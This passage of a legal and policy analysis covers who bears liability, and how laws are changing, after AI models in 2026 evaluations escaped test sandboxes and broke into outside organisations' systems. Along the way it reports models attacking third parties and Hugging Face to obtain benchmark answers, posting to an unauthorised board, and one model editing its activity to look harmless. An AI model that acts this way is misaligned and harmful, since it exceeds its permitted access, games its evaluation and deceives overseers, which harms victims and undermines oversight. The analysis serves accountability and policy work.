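Repeated incidents could make it harder for a company to claim ignorance. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company could plausibly say it had not known its models might do this. Anthropic's figures give his argument some support. It found about one break-in for every 23,500 runs it searched. A company that knew that rate, left the connection open and carried out another 141,006 runs could expect about six more break-ins. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one would be over 99%.

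Even so, expecting a break-in somewhere is not the same as intending a particular one. A construction company may know that accidents will probably injure someone on a large enough project, but courts do not usually treat it as having knowingly injured that person. Kajunju's argument is stronger against staff who learn that a particular connection is open and let the runs continue, because they would know the fact that makes the access unauthorised. Apparently, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that fact before July.

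British law has much the same gap. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence only if they intend to gain access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but they must still know that what they are doing is unauthorised. UK AISI deliberately left internet access open in its July tests so that the models could download tools. Nothing published suggests that its staff knew the models would act against outsiders.

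### Negligence

A victim who wants compensation has a better chance in a civil court, where the standard of proof is lower and the victim does not always have to prove intent. The legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most such claims to rest on negligence. A claimant has to prove four things:

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have.
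- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was a foreseeable kind of harm.
- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates.

One well-known test of breach comes from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss, the omission is careless when

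*B* < *P* × *L*

If checking a test environment for open connections takes $2,000 of an engineer's time, and a break-in would cost its victim $2 million, the check is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of a break-in by more than one in 1,000. At the rate Anthropic found, an evaluator doing 3,000 runs with the connection open would have had about a 12% chance of at least one break-in. Nobody knew that rate beforehand, and a court has to judge what the companies could reasonably have expected. But the check would have been worthwhile even if they had expected a chance a hundred times lower.

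A victim suing the developer would argue that it owed a duty of care to anyone its model might foreseeably attack, and that it breached this duty by switching off the safeguards without confirming that the sandbox was sealed. The developer would reply that the test required switching them off. That is a good reason for disabling the safeguards, but it doesn't excuse the failure to check the sandbox first.

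Causation would be unusually easy to argue, because Anthropic has said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that analysed Anthropic's disclosure for its clients, also points out that the classifiers and monitoring were missing.

The developer's best defence would be that nobody could have foreseen the harm, but that defence is getting weaker. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that showing foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen" (eNCA, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, 2026). A victim of the earliest break-ins would need evidence of earlier warnings, which may exist. Frazier, Salib and Patja (2026), in *Lawfare Daily*, discuss an episode in May 2026, when someone at OpenAI found that a model had been posting to an unauthorised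 message board. The employee removed the board without raising an alarm. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, cautions that the employee may not have realised that several agents were using it. The episode would help a claim against OpenAI much more than one against Anthropic, whose staff had no reason to know about it.

The claim against Irregular, the evaluator, would be simpler in some ways. Irregular ran the machines that launched the attacks and left them connected to the internet. In one exercise, it also failed to notice that a real domain had the same name as its fictional company. Irregular said it was under time pressure, but that would not excuse the mistake, because a company that cannot test safely in three days can ask for more time. Martin reports that Irregular's spokesperson said the incidents arose from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue",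 which could also help a victim show a common cause.

Irregular could answer that it did not know how far the models would go. Anthropic had trained them and knew more about their behavior. This might reduce Irregular's share of the blame but would probably not defeat the claim, because a firm that runs hacking tools on a network should expect them to reach any system accessible from it.

Each company might also say that the other caused the harm. The law does not require a single cause, so both can be liable if either could have prevented the break-in by taking proper care. California's Assembly Bill 316 also stops anyone who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself. According to the Independent Tribune, defendants can still argue that their own conduct did not cause the injury, or that others share responsibility.

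Those others could include the victims. According to Irregular, the company with the matching name was poorly protected, and in the PyPI case the security company's own scanner leaked the company's passwords. Most US states would reduce the damages by the victim's share of the fault, and some bar the claim if that share is large enough.

### The problem of financial loss

Damage may be the hardest element to prove. The likely losses are the cost of investigating the break-in, restoring data and warning customers. In many US states, the economic loss rule generally prevents a claimant from recovering purely financial losses in negligence unless there was also an injury or damage to property. Deleting a user account might count as damage to property, but courts disagree about whether data is property for this purpose. The claim would be weaker if a model only read the data.

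The CFAA covers these costs better. It allows civil claims by anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation, and it counts the cost of responding to a break-in as a loss, though losses must usually total at least $5,000 in a year. Cohen and colleagues see this as a possible route for victims. But the victim has to prove a violation, which requires showing that the access was intentional, and the same provision rules out claims for the negligent design of software. A victim who can't prove intent may be left with an ordinary negligence claim, which may not cover the loss.

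Evidence is a further obstacle. Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm held the main record of it. A victim would have to demand the transcripts and network logs during a lawsuit. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to lower a safeguard, including the risks they considered and who approved it, because a careful risk assessment can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness. The same document could help a victim if it shows that the company knew of a danger and went ahead without addressing it.

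### Is the developer liable for its contractor's mistakes?

An employer is usually liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, but a client is generally not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, because the contractor decides how to do the job. If a roofer drops a tile on a passer-by, the passer-by normally has a claim against the roofing firm, not the homeowner who hired it. A developer could try to rely on this rule if the open connection was purely Irregular's mistake.

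The rule does not protect a client from liability for its own carelessness. A client can be liable for choosing an incompetent contractor, giving unsafe instructions, or keeping control of part of the work and handling it badly. In the Irregular tests, the developers decided which safeguards to remove, and Anthropic has described the prompt, which incorrectly stated that there was no internet access, as its own. A developer also normally runs the model on its own servers, so it resembles a client that supplies faulty equipment and helps to operate it.

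The other important exception covers inherently dangerous work. If the client should recognise that a job will probably harm others without special precautions, the client can be liable when the contractor omits them. Demolition beside an occupied house is a typical example. The client is not liable for carelessness unrelated to the danger, such as careless driving on the way to the site.

A victim could argue that having a model attack computers with its usual safeguards removed is work of this kind, and that a sealed sandbox is the special precaution it requires. Irregular's mistake would then resemble the wall falling on the neighbour's house more than the traffic accident, because the sandbox exists to prevent the model from escaping. A court might still hesitate, since judges developed the exception mainly for physical harm. It is simpler to argue that the developer itself was careless,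 because that argument depends on decisions the developer undoubtedly made.

These rules could discourage developers from checking their evaluators' sandboxes, because their lawyers might worry that supervising more of a test would increase their liability. But a developer that lowers a model's safeguards is already closely involved, so it would gain little legal protection by not checking. Finding the open connection would also prevent the harm that could lead to a lawsuit.

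### The case for strict liability

Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues that liability for harm from advanced AI should not depend on whether anyone was careless. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), published the day before Anthropic disclosed its incidents, draws on an existing doctrine. American courts hold people who carry on certain "ultrahazardous" activities strictly liable, so they pay for the harm however careful they were. His examples are blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste, which can be useful but carry a serious risk even when everyone takes reasonable care.

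Porcaro argues that advanced AI fits this description. Developers themselves say that models are getting better at breaking into computers and that guardrails will always be imperfect, so some danger to other people's systems will remain. Under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to interpret current research to decide what reasonable care meant. It would also give companies a financial reason to develop better safeguards and stop them from passing the cost of their risks to the public.

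He concedes that the claim might fail, because the doctrine has traditionally applied to activities that threaten physical harm, and most losses from a break-in are financial. He thinks state legislatures could extend the doctrine, or courts might, especially if an attack on a computer had physical consequences.

The doctrine is also hard to apply to Irregular's tests because it is meant for dangers that reasonable care cannot remove, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented those break-ins. A court might therefore decide that ordinary negligence law is enough. The Hugging Face attack fits Porcaro's argument better, since the models escaped an isolated sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. A victim of such an attack might be unable to identify any careless act, but strict liability would still make the developer pay.

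Another objection is that strict liability would penalize testing, which exists to find dangers before the public is exposed to them. A developer could avoid the liability by skipping a risky test, at least until it released the model. This objection is much weaker if the same rule covers harm after release, because skipping the test would then only delay the liability and probably increase it.

The effect on evaluators is more troubling. Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts a model and the company that uses it "jointly and severally" liable, which would let a victim collect the whole loss from either. In an outside test, the developer is usually the host and the evaluator is the user. A firm with a few dozen employees could therefore owe the full cost of an attack by a model it did not build, even if it had not been negligent. Legislators could avoid this by placing strict liability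 only on the developer during tests of unreleased models and making evaluators liable only for negligence. The developer has more money, and it decides whether the model is safe enough to test.

### How contracts move the loss

A developer and an evaluator can agree in advance how to share the cost of a claim. They usually have three tools:

- An indemnity is a promise by one company to reimburse the other for certain losses, such as a claim by an outsider.
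- A liability cap limits how much one company can owe the other.
- Insurance moves part of the loss to an insurer in return for a premium.

The contract's terms do not bind the victim, who never agreed to them. A $250,000 cap between the two companies limits only what one can recover from the other. A court can still order either company to pay the victim more than that.

Suppose that a break-in costs a victim $2 million, and a court decides that the developer was 70% at fault and the evaluator 30%. Their shares are $1.4 million and $600,000. In some US states and for some kinds of loss, the two would be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect everything from the developer because it has more money. The developer would then normally claim $600,000 back from the evaluator. If their contract caps the evaluator's liability to the developer at $250,000, the developer gets only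 that amount and ends up bearing

$2,000,000 − $250,000 = $1,750,000

instead of $1.4 million. The cap has moved $350,000 of the evaluator's share to the developer.

| How the victim recovers the $2 million | Developer bears | Evaluator bears |
|---|---|---|
| All from the developer, with no cap in the contract | $1.4 million | $600,000 |
| All from the developer, with the cap | $1.75 million | $250,000 |
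| All from the evaluator, with the cap | $1.4 million | $600,000 |
| From each company according to its fault, with the cap | $1.4 million | $600,000 |

The cap helps the evaluator only when the victim collects from the developer. If the victim collects from the evaluator, the evaluator can claim $1.4 million from the developer but still bears its own $600,000. An evaluator that wants full protection therefore also needs an indemnity, in which the developer promises to cover outsiders' claims above the cap.

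Where the law makes each company liable only for its own share, the victim bears the risk that one of them cannot pay. If the evaluator in the example had only $100,000, the victim would get $1.4 million from the developer and $100,000 from the evaluator, and would lose the remaining $500,000.

A low cap also gives the evaluator less reason to pay for safety checks, because it will bear less of the cost if a test causes harm. But a small firm may be unable to accept unlimited liability to some of the largest companies in the world, and fewer evaluators would do the work if developers insisted on it. A sensible compromise would cap liability at the amount the evaluator can insure, with no cap for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. The liability terms between Irregular and its clients are not public.

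Professional liability insurance often covers mistakes that cost other people money, but it commonly excludes deliberate wrongdoing. Many policies also exclude obligations that a company has only because it agreed to them in a contract, so an evaluator that signs a generous indemnity may find that its insurer will not pay for it.

The largest risks may be uninsurable. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A $2 million break-in is a far smaller loss, and in practice its coverage depends on whether the policy includes AI agents and whether its limit is high enough.

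### Lessons from older security and certification cases

No US court appears to have decided who is liable when a model escapes from an evaluator's sandbox. Earlier disputes about security firms and product testers cover parts of the question.

In *Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave*, a Las Vegas casino operator sued the security contractor it had hired after a 2013 breach exposed the credit card details of up to 300,000 customers. Trustwave reported that the breach was "contained" and recommended ways to prevent another, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2016). Affinity later alleged that Trustwave had not investigated properly. In September 2016 a federal judge in Nevada let the claims for breach of contract and fraud proceed but dismissed some of the negligence allegations (Trader, *Trustwave Must Face Casino Co.'s Fraud Claims In Breach Row*, 2016).

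The judge decided only that Affinity had alleged enough for the case to continue. There appears to be no published judgment on whether Trustwave did poor work. Still, the ruling suggests that a developer could sue its evaluator under the contract for falsely assuring it that a sandbox was sealed, and perhaps for fraud if the evaluator knew the assurance was false. An outsider could not bring the contract claim, because it has no contract with the evaluator.

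In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland*, the outsider was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received breast implants that the French company PIP had filled with cheap industrial silicone. PIP had paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to assess its quality system, and TÜV had not discovered the fraud. Schmitt sued TÜV for €40,000. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the devices themselves, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law.

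Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, because TÜV had received no evidence that should have made it investigate further. But a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent towards other patients with PIP implants. Courts can thus reach different results about the same certifier, depending on what they think it should have noticed.

TÜV failed to detect a danger that its client had created, whereas Irregular's own tests caused the harm. *Schmitt* is therefore more relevant to an evaluator that approves a model which later hurts someone. But the idea that warning signs increase a tester's duties applies in both cases. An evaluator that sees an unexplained outside connection in its logs would struggle to argue that it had no reason to investigate.

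Security testers have also faced criminal charges. In September 2019 police arrested Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, employees of the security firm Coalfire, inside a courthouse in Dallas County, Iowa. The Iowa Judicial Branch had hired them to test its security and had authorised physical break-ins at five locations, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026). The county sheriff did not accept that state officials could authorise a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors charged the men with burglary and later reduced the charge to trespass.

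The authorities dropped all charges against DeMercurio and Wynn in January 2020 (Security Boulevard, *Exculpated*, 2020). The two men sued Dallas County and its sheriff for wrongful arrest and defamation, and in January 2026 the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000 (Diaz, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, 2026). Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the arrest was unlawful.

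The two testers had written permission, but clearing their names took months because the client that gave it did not control the building. An AI evaluator has the same problem on a larger scale. A developer can authorise attacks on a sandbox and its own systems, but not on someone else's website. The contract may show that the staff meant no harm, which would matter greatly in a criminal case, but it gives the victim no reason to accept the loss.

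### What victims, prosecutors and courts have done

As of early December 2026, no victim of the Irregular tests appears to have sued publicly. Hugging Face, the best-known victim of an AI break-in, has not sued either. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action for the time being, eNCA reports. The organisations hit in Irregular's tests may have settled privately, or may have decided that a lawsuit would cost more than they had lost and would reveal their names and weak passwords.

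Prosecutors have not acted publicly either. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", according to Tucker. That would exclude developers whose tests went wrong. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported in mid-October that OpenAI faced no criminal charges, and none appears to have followed. In June, before the incidents became public, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritise hacking cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally, but the order did not change what prosecutors have to prove.

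The existing lawsuits come from campaign groups and a state government. On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. LASST brought the claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking statute (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). It wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, and does not ask for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

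Since LASST was not itself hacked, it has to show that it has the right to sue. It says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this one has some chance. LASST also relies on Assembly Bill 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents. That would remove one defence, but LASST would still have to show that OpenAI's conduct meets the state's legal definition of hacking.

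In November four other non-profits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. They named all four developers whose models had escaped during Irregular's tests, but not Irregular. They too want court orders rather than compensation, and may have left Irregular out because an order against one evaluator would not stop the developers from testing elsewhere.

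California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

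Bonta's complaint argues much as a negligence claim would. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). If a judge agreed, future victims could cite the reasoning against other developers, though they would still have to prove the facts of their own cases.

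The state also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The total would depend on how the court counts violations. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and Hugging Face recorded roughly 17,000 actions. OpenAI would owe about $1.75 million if each agent counted as one violation, or about $42.5 million if each action did. The state would collect the penalties, so they would not compensate Hugging Face.

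In the closest appellate ruling so far, a US appeals court found on 5 August that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that agents from the AI company Perplexity had violated the CFAA by covertly entering customers' private Amazon accounts. The Independent Tribune notes that those agents were acting for human users. The owners of the systems in Irregular's tests had not asked a model to log in, so the ruling offers the developers little protection.

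The CFAA generally allows victims to sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, so a company that learned of a break-in in July 2026 could wait until the summer of 2028 to file a claim.

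## How have laws, and the prospect of laws, changed outside testing?

As of early December 2026, no US state or federal law in force requires an AI developer to have outsiders test its models. The European Union comes closest, through a code of practice that most of the largest developers have signed. Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly outside audits starting in 2028. Most other rules require developers to say whether they used outside evaluators. Developers adopted much of their present testing voluntarily, while legislators were still debating bills.

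### Laws that require outside testing or audits

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. The provider's own staff may do the testing. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

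The Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment.
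- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

A developer that relies on the failed search for evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could apply often, because few organisations can do the evaluations. A developer whose terms deter evaluators might also be able to use it, unless the Commission's AI Office looks closely at how the developer searched.

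In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

Illinois adopted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Starting in 2028, it requires a yearly independent audit of any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only US AI law with such a requirement, though Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

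The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements, but does not have to test a model. Those requirements include publishing and following a "frontier AI framework", the company's own plan for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess those risks. The Act sets no minimum number of outside tests, so a company could arguably comply with a plan that rarely uses outsiders.

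The company chooses and pays its auditor, but payment cannot depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that already earns fees from testing a developer's models could also audit that developer. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days. The penalty for skipping the audit is up to $1 million for a first violation, or at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

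There is little evidence so far that legal requirements have improved outside testing. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after the EU duties began, still had much less time than the Code's 20 business days. The Illinois audits have not started. But the AI Office has begun asking developers about external evaluation, which may make the Code's promises harder for developers to ignore.

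### Laws that require developers to disclose outside testing

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure instead of the audits proposed in SB 1047. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by disclosing that.

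New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows the same model and takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template common to the three states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that neither California nor New York requires an audit.

Disclosure laws have probably changed little at the companies that already published system cards. OpenAI named an outside evaluator in its GPT-4 system card in 2023, almost three years before SB 53 took effect. The Illinois Act lets developers make the required disclosures in a system card, so it largely makes an existing practice mandatory. The requirement could still matter if a developer later wanted to publish less. No published study appears to have compared disclosures before and after SB 53.

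The duty also has a gap for security testing. It applies when a developer "deploys" a model, and the Illinois Act does not count giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation as deployment. Anthropic could therefore give Irregular an unreleased research model without publishing anything about it, and if Anthropic never released the model, no transparency report would have to mention it.

| Law | Must outsiders test or audit? | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting a qualifying incident |
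|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Signatories must use outside evaluators, with two exceptions | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Two to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | No, but large developers must disclose whether they did | January 2026 | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | No, but large developers must disclose whether they did | January 2027 | 72 hours |
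| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit of large developers from 2028 | January 2027 | 72 hours |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In all four cases the duty belongs to the developer, even when a contractor runs the test. The Illinois Act's 72-hour period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the evaluator notices first, the period doesn't start until the developer finds out, and the Act doesn't require the evaluator to tell anyone. Any deadline for the evaluator to tell the developer therefore has to be set in their contract.

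### Why reporting the break-ins was arguably not mandatory

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether the state laws would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. All three use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury
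- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. OpenAI's models got past their restrictions to steal a benchmark's answers, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may simply have used every available means, without trying to hide anything from OpenAI. The test was designed to measure hacking ability rather than to provoke an escape, which favours reporting. The hardest requirement to meet is the link to catastrophic risk, because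 the actual harm was limited. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law arguably did not require a report.

The case for mandatory reporting is weaker still for Irregular's tests. The models found an open connection and, by Anthropic's account, misjudged where they were rather than deceiving Anthropic. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but this misled the people who ran an open-source project, not the model's developer. SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time.

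Officials would not have learned much from a report in any case, because the Illinois Act requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement". Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced dangerous capabilities and security failures, even when nobody was harmed. They would let agencies demand details, such as how the developer had set up its sandbox and how long it took to detect the escape. To limit the burden, they would allow less urgent reports to come later or in periodic batches.

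Their strongest argument is that, under the current definition, a developer doesn't have to report an incident until it knows what the incident means. Anthropic needed more than a month of study to revise its view of why its models broke in. A law that depends on whether a model was deceptive or on an incident's wider implications will miss many cases in the first days, when a warning would help most.

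The EU's Code is broader and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July, so if they qualified, it should have told the AI Office by 29 July, the day before it published. It may have done so privately. But whether EU law covers such tests is disputed.

### The European Commission's questions

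In October 2026 the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests as a first test of the new rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that they concerned the Hugging Face attack and the break-ins by Claude models at three organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

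The Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December, though a decision could slip into January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were still assessing the companies' answers. A company that has broken the rules could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

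The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute what the Act covers. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and a pre-release hacking test in a sandbox fits that description well. If testing triggered all of the Act's duties, developers would also have a reason to test less.

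The same article does not exclude "testing in real world conditions." The Commission could argue that a test stopped being laboratory research once the model reached a live system. The companies could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and that nobody planned these break-ins. The companies' reading is closer to the wording, but it would give a developer more protection if its model escapes by accident than if it arranges a supervised trial outside the laboratory.

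The Commission has a better argument based on timing. Its 2025 guidelines say a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, so a provider's duty to manage risk can cover the period before release. On this view, a developer that sells a model in the EU must also show that it tested the model safely. The argument works for models that reached the market, such as Claude Opus 4.7, but not for a research prototype that never did. The Commission may also have to show that it can act on events that happened after the duties took effect but before its enforcement powers began in August 2026.

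The Act places these duties on the provider, so the developers could not easily avoid them by pointing to Irregular's role or its contract. The Commission's reported questions went only to OpenAI and Anthropic, although models from Google and Meta also broke into companies during Irregular's tests.

American inquiries have so far been political. Tucker reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened a congressional investigation in September 2026. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone in the industry who broke criminal law.

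### Voluntary tests and two federal bills

The federal government has a framework for testing models' hacking ability, but only if developers agree. President Trump ordered the framework on 2 June 2026, and the White House finished it by the deadline, around the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests take place before a model's wider release and that officials were discussing next steps.

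The main bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create a legal duty. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It grew out of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, so they had started work before the break-ins became public, but the disclosures strengthened their case. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited that week's escape from a test environment. The bill was still pending in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

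The bill would require large developers to undergo a yearly audit, much like the one in Illinois, of whether they had followed their own frameworks. Very large developers would also have to retain an "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts the threshold for very large developers at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years.

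Verification would work as follows, according to the bill's text in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026):

1. The Commerce Department licenses organisations that can show their independence from the AI industry and present an adequate plan for assessing developers.
2. The developer chooses a licensed organisation and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the organisation sends a report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot block or soften it first.
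4. The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the organisation has seven more days to say whether those plans are adequate.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department a response that includes the organisation's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

The department could revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The organisation could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give evaluators a reason to report problems clearly. The required responses would also address the Belfer Center's finding that developers rarely document what they do about significant risks.

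An organisation could hire specialists for part of an assessment, such as Irregular to test hacking ability, but would remain fully responsible for the result, including any errors in the report. The verification section does not specify who must seal a test environment or who is responsible for a break-in during a test, but the department could add such requirements by regulation.

Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft would apply at or above 10^25 operations and $500 million in revenue. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for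 them.

| Proposal or law | Who may evaluate | What they judge | Limits on payment by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | Payment cannot depend on results |
| FRONTIER audit | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Payment cannot depend on results |
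| FRONTIER verification | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department | Whether the developer's safeguards are adequate | Conflict-of-interest rules to come from the department |
| Anthropic's draft | An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department | Catastrophic risks from the developer's models and practices | Payment cannot depend on results |

Both bills would give an evaluator 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent catastrophic risk, but they also differ on what could happen next. The FRONTIER Act would let the department suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time after a fuller one. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

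Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson calling the company's proposals "sensible policies". According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that policymakers had asked to see the company's ideas in bill form and that the draft did not include everything it wanted. After criticism from safety advocates, Cimino said Anthropic would revise the wording that overrides state laws. Hashim is critical of the draft overall but thinks its rules on company security and containment failures improve on those in the FRONTIER Act. Those rules are the most relevant to what went wrong in 2026.

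Licensing is the better way to choose evaluators, because a developer could otherwise hire the least demanding one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". But licensing requires a competent body to run it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on LessWrong, argues that the bill gives one new official a long list of duties but does little to set up the office.

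### Protection from liability in return for verification

The FRONTIER Act would bar victims from suing a licensed evaluator over their losses if a catastrophic risk materialised in a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the evaluator's wilful misconduct, so victims could not sue over financial losses. They would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an evaluator that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it.

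The case for this protection resembles the case for capping an evaluator's liability by contract, except that the possible losses are far larger. Without protection, competent firms might refuse the work, or fill their reports with so many warnings that nobody could use them. Victims could still sue the developer, which built the model and profits from it.

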